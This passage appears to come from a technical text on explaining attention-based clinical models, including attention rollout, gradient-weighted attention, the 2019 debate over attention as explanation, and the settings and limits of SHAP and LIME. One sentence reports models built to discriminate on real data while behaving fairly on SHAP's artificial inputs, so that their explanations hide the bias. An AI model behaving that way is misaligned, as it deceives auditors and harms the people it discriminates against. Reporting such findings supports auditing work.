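| Heart rate | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.50 |
| Lactate | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.350 | 0.60 |
| Glucose | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.40 |

Averaging the two heads ranks heart rate first because both give it a fair amount of weight, while taking the maximum ranks lactate first because one head gives it 0.60. The maxima add up to 1.50, so a reader cannot treat them as shares of a whole.

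Neither formula accounts for whether a head affects the prediction. If later layers make little use of head 1, its 0.60 for lactate means little. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, point to earlier evidence that heads differ in importance and conclude that a plain average distorts the result. The weights also leave out the value vectors they multiply. A large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the output.

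### Tracing attention back through the layers

The last layer's weights apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing them back to the input. Both begin by averaging the heads of each layer into one matrix $W_l$. They then allow for the residual connection, a shortcut that adds an element's old vector to the output of the attention layer, by mixing in the identity matrix $I$:

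$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} W_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices to get $R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$. Each entry of $R$ is a sum over all paths from a final vector down to an input element, where each path contributes the product of its weights.

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. An element's score is the largest total flow that can run from the final vector down to it. A path can carry no more than the smallest weight along it, and paths that share a pipe share its capacity.

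As an example, a two-layer network reads two words and predicts from the final vector at position 1. In the top layer, position 1 puts an attention weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on position 2. In the bottom layer, position 1 puts 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on position 2, while position 2 puts 0.8 on position 1 and 0.2 on itself.

| Method | Word 1 | Word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-layer weights | 0.20 | 0.80 |
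| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Attention flow | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Rollout gives word 1 a score of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, although the top layer seems to favour word 2. The vector at position 2 already contains a good deal of word 1, and position 1 keeps much of its own vector through the residual connection. Flow ranks the words in the same order but separates them less sharply, and its scores do not sum to one.

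Doubling the length of the input makes rollout take about four times as long and flow about sixteen times as long. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason. Flow is still of theoretical interest because a later proof links it to Shapley values.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer network that predicted with 96% accuracy whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured the effect on the prediction. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between this effect and the last layer's raw weights averaged 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

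The improvement was much smaller on DistilBERT, a pretrained language model tested on the sentiment of 100 sentences. The scores' correlations with the gradients of the output with respect to the input were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout's success on a small network with a simple grammatical task is therefore weak support for using it on a large one.

Like the mean and the maximum, rollout and flow don't use the model's output. For a given input, the rollout map for "sepsis" is identical to the one for "no sepsis", so it cannot separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it.

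### Gradient-weighted attention

Gradient-weighted attention brings in the output $y$ by asking how much $y$ would change if a particular weight rose slightly. Chefer and colleagues compute the scores for each layer as

$$\bar{A}_l = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(l,h)}} \odot A^{(l,h)}\right)$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}$ is the attention matrix of one head, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The method carries the scores through the network by starting with $R = I$ and updating it at each layer with $R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_l R$. The explanation is the classification token's row of the final $R$.

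Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, use the same products but do not trace paths. They add up what each element receives from all $N$ elements in all $L$ layers:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{LHN}\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} a^{(l,h)}_{ij}\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial a^{(l,h)}_{ij}}\right)$$

The direction of the sum matters because the weights an element gives out always sum to one, so adding up plain attention along the rows of the matrix would give every word the same score.

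For the two heads above, suppose all three gradients in head 1 are 0.2, and those in head 2 are −0.4 for heart rate, 0.2 for lactate and 1.0 for glucose. The average products are then 0.035 for heart rate, 0.07 for lactate and 0.205 for glucose. Glucose now ranks first, although it ranked last under both the mean and the maximum.

Barkan and colleagues set negative gradients to zero because they found that many attention weights in the language model BERT were close to zero and had negative gradients. Together, these obscured the few large positive products of weight and gradient. When they kept only the top-ranked 30% of words in film reviews, the model's F1 score was 0.949 with the negative gradients removed and 0.743 with them left in.

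Removing negative gradients hides evidence against the prediction, so a measurement that lowered the predicted risk of sepsis can score zero, just like one that had no effect. The developer must also choose which output to differentiate. Barkan and colleagues used the score of the correct class, but nobody knows the correct class at the bedside, so a hospital system would have to use the predicted class.

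Another problem is that the gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone, but the softmax forces the weights in a row to sum to one. In head 1 of the example, where all gradients are equal, shifting a little attention from one measurement to another would leave the output almost unchanged. The method still gives lactate more credit than heart rate in that head.

### The dispute of 2019

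Researchers were already comparing attention weights with gradients in 2019, when three papers disputed whether the weights explain anything. All three studied mainly recurrent networks and the weights of a single, final attention layer. These models had no multiple heads to combine, but their recurrent encoders mixed information from neighbouring words into each word's representation before attention weighted it.

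Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement. It is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For recurrent networks, the mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

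With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, the range was 0.48 to 0.84, which suggests that much of the disagreement arose because information from different words was mixed before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth and that irrelevant words add noise to τ. But on all but one of the datasets, gradients agreed with the effect of deleting single words much better than attention did, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

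They then froze the word vectors of a trained network and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the network gave "waste" a high weight. Shuffling the weights at random changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by at most 0.01. For the same review, the search found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste". Across the datasets, the search often found weights almost as different from the original ones as the measure allows.

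Different attention weights can easily give the same prediction. In a classifier with two classes, the prediction depends on $\sum_j a_j s_j$, where $a_j$ is the attention weight on word $j$ and $s_j$ measures how strongly that word's vector pushes toward one class. If three words have $s_j$ values of 3, 1 and 2, then weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a total of 2, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The film reviews averaged 179 words, so there are far more ways to change the weights without changing the total.

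The experiment shows that a heatmap alone cannot establish that "waste" decided the prediction. Jain and Wallace concede that the experiment does not show that the network would ever have produced the alternative weights. However, shuffling the weights did change the prediction when the network found diabetes in a discharge summary, probably because a few words were strong indicators.

Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding standard in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asking only whether the weights identify which vectors matter to the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and checked whether the predicted class changed. In recurrent networks that attended over sentences, removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of documents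 neither removal changed the predicted class.

They next removed weights one at a time, from highest to lowest, until the class changed, and compared this with other orders of removal. For every network with an encoder, the documents in which gradient order changed the class sooner than attention order were at least 1.6 times as many as those in which attention order was sooner. Ordering by the gradient multiplied by the weight, the product used in gradient-weighted attention, often did slightly better still. In networks without an encoder, where each vector stood for one word, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

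The predicted class can stay the same after many vectors are removed because the evidence is spread over several sentences, so a late change does not necessarily mean that the attention ranking is poor. The comparison with gradients is stronger evidence against the attention ranking, since ranking by gradients produced shorter lists of decisive vectors that the attention ranking had missed. Serrano and Smith could not find the shortest possible lists because there are too many subsets to test, and they tested only text classification.

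Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the parameters that compute them and had searched for new ones for each document. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention offers one explanation of a prediction, and that the existence of another doesn't make it false.

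A fairer test, they argued, would train a complete second network to produce different weights. They trained network $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original network $b$ while moving its attention away, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the two predictions, KL measures the difference between the two sets of attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much KL counts. They also trained a version with equal weights for all words. The last column gives the average distance between the alternative and original weights, from 0 (identical) to 0.69 (no overlap).

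| Task | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | F1, trained alternative | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDb film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| SST film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |

On two news datasets, replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones lowered F1 by less than 0.01, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, the learned weights clearly helped, but a network with quite different weights did just as well. The fairer test therefore still supported a milder form of Jain and Wallace's central finding.

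Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the original design from eight random seeds to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. The weights were fairly stable on SST, but on diabetes the weights for negative cases varied widely between seeds, which makes the extreme alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.

Their last test used attention weights to guide a simple network that processed each word separately. On IMDb, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from the recurrent network. With weights from a trained alternative network, it scored 0.700, even though the alternative network still classified reviews with an F1 of 0.905. The result for diabetes is less informative because the alternative network used there was already less accurate. On anaemia, the alternative weights guided the simple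 network as well as the original ones did.

Ordinary training seems to direct attention toward informative words on most of these tasks. This is evidence that the weights are useful, but not that the recurrent network depended on those words. The alternative IMDb model was just as accurate even though its weights were a poor guide to individual words, presumably because its encoder had spread information across the words' representations.

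Later work found similarly mixed results. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) covers five prediction tasks in two sets of medical records. Attention substantially improved performance, but the results did not justify reading the weights as explanations. *Is Attention Interpretation?* describes synthetic datasets in which the important elements are known. Attention often matched those elements, but some models classified accurately while their attention fell elsewhere, and their accuracy did not reveal the mismatch. *Order in the Court* (2021) recounts that Bastings and Filippova asked in 2020 why researchers need attention as an explanation when other measures of input importance already exist.

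None of the 2019 experiments tested a Transformer's multi-head self-attention, so their numbers do not apply directly to a network like CNN-ViT. The underlying problem still applies, because a Transformer's deeper layers also attend to vectors that mix information from several parts of the input.

### One thousand networks, one patient

Eight seeds give only a rough picture of how attention varies. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) used ten training runs and found that the elements in the top fifth of the attention ranking changed from run to run. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of a recurrent network with attention on clinical time series, changing only the random starting parameters. The networks predicted death and sorted patients by the severity of their condition. For the same patient, attention scores differed significantly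 between versions, and the networks did not consistently emphasise the same measurements at the same times.

This is a serious problem for anyone who reads attention as information about a patient. Suppose two networks are trained on the same data and differ only in their random start. For the same patient, one emphasises lactate at hour 30 and the other emphasises blood pressure at hour 12. A nurse who concludes from the first map that lactate is driving the illness is treating a result of one training run as information about the patient. If the hospital retrains the network, the map may emphasise a different measurement.

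Inconsistency between attention maps does not by itself prove that any one map is unfaithful, although Yadav and Subbian also treat it as a challenge to faithfulness. If lactate and blood pressure are closely correlated, one network may learn to use lactate and another blood pressure, with equally good predictions. Their attention maps would differ, but each could correctly show what its network depends on.

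To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to intervene in each network separately, for example by replacing the lactate value and checking whether the prediction changes in the networks that emphasise it. If such replacements had the same effect across networks while attention varied, the weights would be varying for reasons unrelated to the prediction, which would be evidence against their faithfulness.

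*Is Attention Interpretation?* proposes averaging attention over an ensemble of many networks, which gives a steadier map. But this map describes the ensemble, so if the hospital uses a single network to raise the alarm, the map may highlight measurements that this network hardly uses.

### Diabetes in a Korean health survey

Kim and colleagues examined attention in a simpler setting, with one weight per variable and no time series. They used survey data from 33,065 Koreans to predict whether a person had diabetes. They included fasting blood glucose, a very strong indicator of the disease, among the 127 input variables to see whether it would receive a high attention weight.

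The attention networks had either one attention layer or twenty, with or without uncertainty modelling, which means drawing the attention values from a learned probability distribution. The ROC-AUC was 0.948 with one layer and no uncertainty modelling, and 0.976 with twenty layers and uncertainty modelling. A network without attention reached 0.977.

Neither fasting glucose nor age was among the six variables with the highest attention values in any of the four networks. These top-six lists included the amount of walking, flu vaccination, home ownership and receipt of a basic living allowance. Conventional statistics, applied to one variable at a time, ranked age and fasting glucose first, although their top six also included two survey weights unrelated to health.

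Kim and colleagues trained each design on ten overlapping subsets of the data and correlated the resulting attention values. Without uncertainty modelling, the average correlation was 0.01 for one attention layer and 0.10 for twenty. Because the training data also differed between runs, the random start is not the only possible cause of these low correlations.

Their measure of concentration, the sum of the squared attention values, averaged 0.236 for the plain single-layer network, about what four equally weighted variables would give. But when the attention values were averaged over the ten runs, no variable had more than 0.062. This is because attention was concentrated on a few variables in each run, but those variables differed from run to run.

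Uncertainty modelling raised the correlations to 0.99 for one layer and 0.66 for twenty, but it also reduced the concentration of the weights to 0.01, close to the 0.008 that 127 equal weights would give. In the single-layer version, walking had a value of 0.050 and the next variable only 0.017. A single outlier that recurs in every run can produce a very high correlation, so the 0.99 is weak evidence that the network ranks the other 126 variables reliably.

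The way Kim and colleagues coded missing answers is another reason for caution. They scaled ordinary values to between 0 and 1 but entered missing answers as 99,999. Since these networks multiply each variable by its attention value, a weight of 0.0001 on a missing answer contributes about 10, ten times as much as a weight of 1 on the highest ordinary value. Kim and colleagues say that this coding is not robust. The attention values may partly reflect how the networks adjusted to missing answers.

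The absence of glucose from the lists is striking, but the networks may still have used it. An effect size describes how one variable differs between people with and without diabetes, so it doesn't capture how a network can combine many related variables. A more direct test would be to swap glucose readings between people and measure how much the predictions change.

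## Running SHAP and LIME on an attention model

SHAP and LIME do for many variables what the glucose test would do for one. They are a more direct test of what the model depends on than reading its attention weights, but their scores also depend on settings the analyst chooses.

In *Enhancing chronic disease management*, Aamir, Yu and colleagues (2026) built several systems to predict which chronic diseases an elderly patient has, including a graph network with attention, and ran SHAP and LIME on each. For LIME, they used 5,000 perturbed inputs per prediction and a kernel width of $0.25\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, and fitted the scores by ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. For SHAP, they used KernelSHAP. Their three datasets had 230, 290 and 116 features.

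### Choosing the settings

The analyst first decides what counts as one feature. A 48-hour sepsis record with 40 measurements per hour holds 1,920 values. SHAP can score each value, each of the 40 measurements over the whole record, or each of the twelve four-hour blocks that CNN-ViT attends to. Twelve blocks form only 4,096 subsets, few enough to compute exact Shapley values, but the scores would show when something important happened, not what it was. In a text, the unit may be a phrase, a word or a token, which is the unit of text a language model processes. In an image, it may be a patch or a larger region. Aamir and colleagues list disease profiles, latent factors and graph embeddings among the inputs they perturbed. A doctor can interpret a score for hypertension, but not one for a single number in an embedding.

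The analyst must next choose a reference input. In a linear model with coefficient $\beta$, a feature with value $x$ and reference value $r$ gets the score $\beta(x - r)$. If the coefficient for heart rate is 0.01 and the patient's rate is 95, a reference of 85 gives a score of 0.10 and a reference of zero gives 0.95. Zero is a sensible reference in the sepsis network, where it stands for the average after scaling, but on raw data it would mean the patient had no heartbeat. With text, the analyst can delete a word or replace it with a mask token. These methods differ in an attention model because deleting a word shifts its attention to the remaining words, whereas a mask token still receives some.

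*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared a reference of zeros with the average training series, using five datasets and four classifiers. The two usually led to explanations of similar quality, and the average was sometimes better. None of the classifiers used attention. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) varied the background data ten times for one record in each of four datasets, and KernelSHAP's scores changed the most. One record per dataset is weak evidence, but an analyst can easily repeat the test by running SHAP with a second reference, such as the average survivor instead of the average patient. If a measurement ranks high with only one of them, its importance depends on the choice of reference.

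The number of samples limits the precision of the scores. With 5,000 perturbed inputs, Aamir and colleagues had about 22 per feature in the 230-feature dataset and 43 in the smallest. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error would take 20,000 inputs. KernelSHAP also evaluates each sampled subset once for every background case, so 2,000 subsets and 100 background cases require 200,000 model evaluations. Aamir and colleagues give neither number in describing their explanation pipeline, so readers cannot tell how precise the SHAP scores are or what the patient is compared with. *We need to explain our explanations* proposes publishing every set of Shapley values with a card that lists such choices and the assumptions behind them.

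LIME's kernel width is the $\sigma$ in its weighting formula. If the features are binary and the squared distance is the number of features that changed, a width of $0.25\sqrt{d}$ gives a weight of $\exp(-16p)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $p$ is the share that changed. The table compares these weights with those for a width three times as large.

| Share of features changed | Weight, width $0.25\sqrt{d}$ | Weight, width $0.75\sqrt{d}$ |
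|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

The narrow kernel bases the explanation on inputs similar to the patient's, but it can leave LIME with very little data. If about half of the features changed in each of the 5,000 inputs, the inputs would have a combined weight of about 2, and the ridge penalty could pull all the scores toward zero. The wide kernel uses more of the data, but LIME's linear model then also describes patients quite unlike this one. Running LIME again at half the width and at double the width shows how much the ranking depends on this setting.

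The last choice is the SHAP estimator. One alternative to KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP, passes differences from the reference input backward through the layers of a neural network. Another, GradientSHAP, draws random points on the straight line between a reference $r$ and the input $x$, and averages the gradients there:

$$\phi_i \approx \text{mean over } r, t \text{ of } (x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r + t(x - r)\bigr), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

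*A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei et al., 2025) describes DeepSHAP as sensitive to the reference input. It describes expected gradients, the method behind GradientSHAP, as more stable but computationally heavy. In a language model, GradientSHAP has to work on word vectors, and most points between two word vectors don't correspond to any word.

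Researchers working on fraud detection have found that SHAP estimators can give different scores for the same model. One quick check is to add up the scores. Their sum should equal the model's output minus its average output on the reference data. A large gap means DeepSHAP has mishandled a layer or GradientSHAP needs more samples. The check doesn't work for KernelSHAP, which forces the sum to match.

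### Inputs unlike anything in training

Replacing one feature at a time can produce records that no patient could have. For example, if a record contains height, weight and body mass index, changing only the index makes the three values inconsistent. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that a model has learned little about such inputs, yet its outputs for them are still used to calculate the scores. They also describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's artificial inputs, so the explanations made the models look fair.

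Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, looked for similar problems in hospital notes. They trained ModernBERT, a Transformer language model, on discharge summaries from a set of 467 patients with kidney stones. The model predicted whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. They discuss both LIME and SHAP but ran only LIME.

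For one demonstration, they wrote a short note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and used LIME to make 500 versions with random words masked. LIME fits its linear model to the attention model's outputs for versions like these. The attention model predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75 for 86 of them (17.2%). One version was missing the patient's sex, the word "chest" and most of the test results, but still scored 0.778.

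The demonstration is weaker than it first appears. Miok and colleagues do not report the model's probability for the intact note, so nobody can tell how much masking changed it. The note was also unlike the training data even before masking. It was only 37 words long and described a heart problem, whereas the training summaries were much longer and came from patients with kidney stones.

Miok and colleagues collected the ten highest-scoring tokens from each of 20 explanations. Underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your" were among the most frequent. After filtering these out, they found more medical terms near the top, including "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy", an examination of the bladder.

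The first list may be faithful to the model, although they treat it as a weakness of LIME. Underscores in these records replace details removed for privacy, and records of long and short stays may well contain different numbers of them. "No" can also matter, as in "no fever". If the model does rely on underscores, filtering them out makes the chart more plausible but hides a fault that the developer needs to know about.

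In a third demonstration, Miok and colleagues deleted the ten tokens LIME ranked highest, one by one, from each of 20 summaries. The model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after the third or fourth. Deleting random tokens had a weaker, more gradual effect. So LIME found tokens that the model depended on, but most of the top ten mattered little, and a chart showing all ten can lead readers to interpret every one.

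An analyst can measure how unusual the perturbed inputs are by training a classifier to tell them from real ones. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (Kapar, Koenen and Jullum, 2025) uses such a classifier to judge synthetic data. If the classifier does little better than chance, the perturbed inputs resemble real records. If it is nearly always right, SHAP or LIME is testing the model on inputs it would not receive in practice. The analyst can then replace the removed features with more realistic values and see whether the feature ranking changes.

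### Correlated features, marginal and conditional SHAP

There are two common ways to fill in a feature that SHAP treats as absent. Marginal SHAP draws its value from the background data without regard to the features that are present. Conditional SHAP draws it from cases that match the patient on those features:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

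Here $x_S$ holds the patient's values for the features in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ holds values for the others. If a patient's systolic pressure is very low, marginal SHAP may combine it with a normal mean pressure, while conditional SHAP would fill in a low one. As *shapr* (2025) explains, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula but estimated it with the marginal one. Standard KernelSHAP charts therefore show marginal values.

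Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, illustrate the difference with the model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$. Each feature has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input to explain is $(1, 1, 1)$. Suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.8:

| Version | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Conditional | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

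The marginal scores follow the coefficients. The conditional scores are closer together because knowing $x_2$ also gives information about $x_3$. At a correlation of 1, both conditional scores would be 2.5.

Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that is not an input to the model. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality in survey data from 25,535 people, using a linear model with age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs. Marginal SHAP gave zero importance to body mass index, which the model did not use, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with the inputs. The conditional result would mislead someone who wants to know what the model computes, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses other features as a stand-in for a feature such as ethnicity.

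Marginal SHAP shows which inputs a model uses to reach its output, while conditional SHAP shows which measurements carry information about that output. Chen and colleagues compared the two on a task suited to each. In a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's top-ranked features to their averages, and the predicted risk fell much more when the features were ranked by marginal SHAP. This was almost bound to happen, since a feature's marginal score in a linear model is exactly the change in output from setting it to its average. For the other task, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40, because the fitted model had kept only some genes from each correlated group.

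Kumar and colleagues see problems with both versions of SHAP. Marginal SHAP needs unrealistic inputs, while conditional SHAP requires a model of how all the features depend on each other, and its scores change with the list of features. In the earlier two-feature risk example, A received 0.30 and B received 0.20. If we add C, an exact copy of B, conditional SHAP gives A 0.333 and gives B and C 0.083 each. B and C together now have 0.167, less than B had alone, although the predictions are the same for every real patient.

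Chen and colleagues reply that neither version is wrong if the analyst picks the one that fits the question. Rozenfeld (2024) disagrees in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, arguing that the conditional version is causally unsound and that analysts should prefer the marginal one. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), SHAP's original developers also adopted the marginal version because of its causal interpretation.

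Marginal SHAP is the better choice for answering the nurse's question about what the sepsis network used, as long as the analyst checks for unrealistic inputs. The causal interpretation applies only to the network. A high score for lactate means that entering a different lactate value would change the alert, not that lowering the patient's lactate would prevent sepsis.

Correlated features also produce many small scores, because they split the credit. An analyst can check for this by grouping strongly correlated measurements into a single feature and running SHAP again. If blood pressure as a whole ranks first when none of its three readings did, the original chart understated its importance. The analyst can also use the shapr software to compute conditional values and compare them with the original ones. A large difference is a sign that correlation affects the ranking.

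### Scores that change between runs

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that LIME's random sampling makes its scores unstable for patients near a decision boundary and those with few similar cases in the data. These are often the patients for whom a doctor most wants an explanation. Miok and colleagues also call LIME unstable, but they infer this from the random sampling and did not repeat any runs.

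Running LIME with at least ten random seeds and reporting the mean and standard deviation of each score shows how stable the scores are. If lactate averages 0.10 and glucose 0.08, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, a single run will often put glucose first, so the chart should not suggest a definite order. Increasing the number of perturbed samples from 5,000 to 20,000 would reduce each standard deviation to about 0.015. The same test works for KernelSHAP.

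Fixing the seed makes the chart reproducible, but every run then repeats the same random error. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) describes DLIME, a variant that gave more stable explanations of clinical risk than LIME. Stable scores can still depend on the kernel width. If scores agree across seeds but change when the width doubles, the model probably curves too much around this patient for a straight line to describe it.

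### Long records and WindowSHAP

The time and memory SHAP needs become a serious problem with long records, which can have thousands of features. In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues used records of brain injury patients with 62 variables over 120 hours, or 7,440 values each. KernelSHAP took 104 seconds and about 90 gigabytes of memory to compute the scores. Each evaluation of a network with self-attention also takes more computation as records get longer, because doubling the number of elements quadruples the number of attention weights.

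WindowSHAP reduces the number of features by giving a single score to a stretch of time. It has three versions:

- Stationary WindowSHAP cuts each variable's record into windows of equal length.
- Sliding WindowSHAP moves one window along the record and, at each position, scores the parts inside and outside it. Each hour's score is an average over the windows that contain it.
- Dynamic WindowSHAP starts with the whole record as one window. It splits any window whose score exceeds a threshold, and stops when no window does or when it reaches a maximum number.

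Merging ten hours into each window cut computing time by 80% on the 120-hour brain injury records. To test the explanations, Nayebi and colleagues altered the highest-ranked time points in 50 test cases from each of three datasets and measured how much the model's loss rose. On bedside monitoring data, the loss rose more than twice as much with WindowSHAP's rankings as with those of KernelSHAP or TimeSHAP, an earlier method for sequences. WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP performed about equally well on the brain injury records, and KernelSHAP did slightly better than both in one of the two tests on intensive care data.

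All three models were recurrent networks. WindowSHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it should also save time on attention models, but the quality of its explanations would have to be tested again. The analyst also has to tune the window settings. The stationary version gives every variable the same window length, even if heart rate changes by the minute and a laboratory value changes once a day. As published, the dynamic version compares a window's signed score with the threshold, so it would never split a window that strongly lowers the predicted risk.

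A window can also hide detail. If a high heart rate raises the risk in one hour and a low one reduces it in the next, the two effects may cancel. Nayebi and colleagues see this as an advantage because it removes noise, but it could also remove a real pattern. Running WindowSHAP again with windows half as long would show whether a seemingly unimportant window contains two strong, opposite effects.

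Simple windows seem good enough for most purposes. Papadeas and colleagues tested eight ways of dividing a time series and found that the number of segments mattered more than the method. Equal-length segments usually did at least as well as more elaborate divisions. Papadeas and colleagues also recommend dividing each segment's score by its length, as WindowSHAP does, before comparing individual time points. For example, a ten-hour window with a score of 0.20 contributes 0.02 per hour, while a two-hour window with a score of 0.10 contributes 0.05 per hour.

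For CNN-ViT, four-hour windows would reduce 1,920 values to 480. They would also match the blocks the network attends to, so a nurse would see SHAP scores and attention weights for the same periods.

### Objections to Shapley values as a measure of importance

Even exact Shapley values with well-chosen reference data may not measure what people mean by importance. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies independent features, each averaging zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5.

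The equal split is defensible, because setting either feature to its average would reduce the output to zero. But as in the two-feature risk example, the scores don't show the joint effect. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes an extension that adds scores for interactions. In the risk example, it would give 0.20 to A, 0.10 to B and 0.20 to the pair. This makes the explanation longer, since 40 measurements form 780 pairs.

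Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values do not show people what to change. In their example, a person's score is $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with $x = 1$ gets the maximum score of 2. The average score is 0, so the Shapley value of $x$ is +2. The person might conclude that raising $x$ further would help, but any change would lower the score. A Shapley value is based on a comparison with the average, so the analyst has to test specific changes to find out which would improve the score.

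A more basic objection comes from Huang and Marques-Silva, who showed in 2023 that exact Shapley values can give zero to a feature that decides a prediction and a positive score to an irrelevant one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two yes-or-no features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
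| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We want to explain the last row. When feature 1 equals 1, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It is 1 if we know only feature 1 and 1.25 if we know only feature 2. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 when it comes first and subtracts 0.25 when it comes second, so its score, the average of the two, is zero. Feature 2 adds 0.50 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is 0.25.

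One possible reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. The scores correctly divide the difference between this output and the average, and feature 2 does affect the output in the rows where feature 1 is 0. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply because people have promoted the scores as measures of a feature's influence on a prediction, and anyone who reads them that way will be misled. Both the reply and the objection are sound. The example breaks none of the Shapley axioms, since the dummy axiom requires a feature with no effect to score zero but allows a feature with an effect to score zero too. But a nurse who sees a bar of zero length would probably assume that the feature has no effect.

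*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's formula and attributes the problem entirely to the way SHAP assigns values to sets of features. It proposes giving a set the value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 would then score 1 and feature 2 would score 0. For a model that outputs probabilities, the analyst must also decide how much the output can change and still count as the same prediction. Proving such a guarantee is practical for a decision tree but very hard for a large attention network.

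A simpler safeguard is to change each feature of the case separately and show the results next to the SHAP chart. In the example, changing feature 2 leaves the output at 1, but changing feature 1 raises it to 1.5, which shows that the output depends on feature 1 even though its SHAP score is zero.

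## Why attention, LIME and SHAP score the same input differently

Attention weights, LIME scores and SHAP scores would disagree even without sampling error, because they measure different quantities. The differences appear in a network with just one attention layer, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### Three tokens and one attention layer

Take a network with one attention head followed by a linear output layer. Its output is

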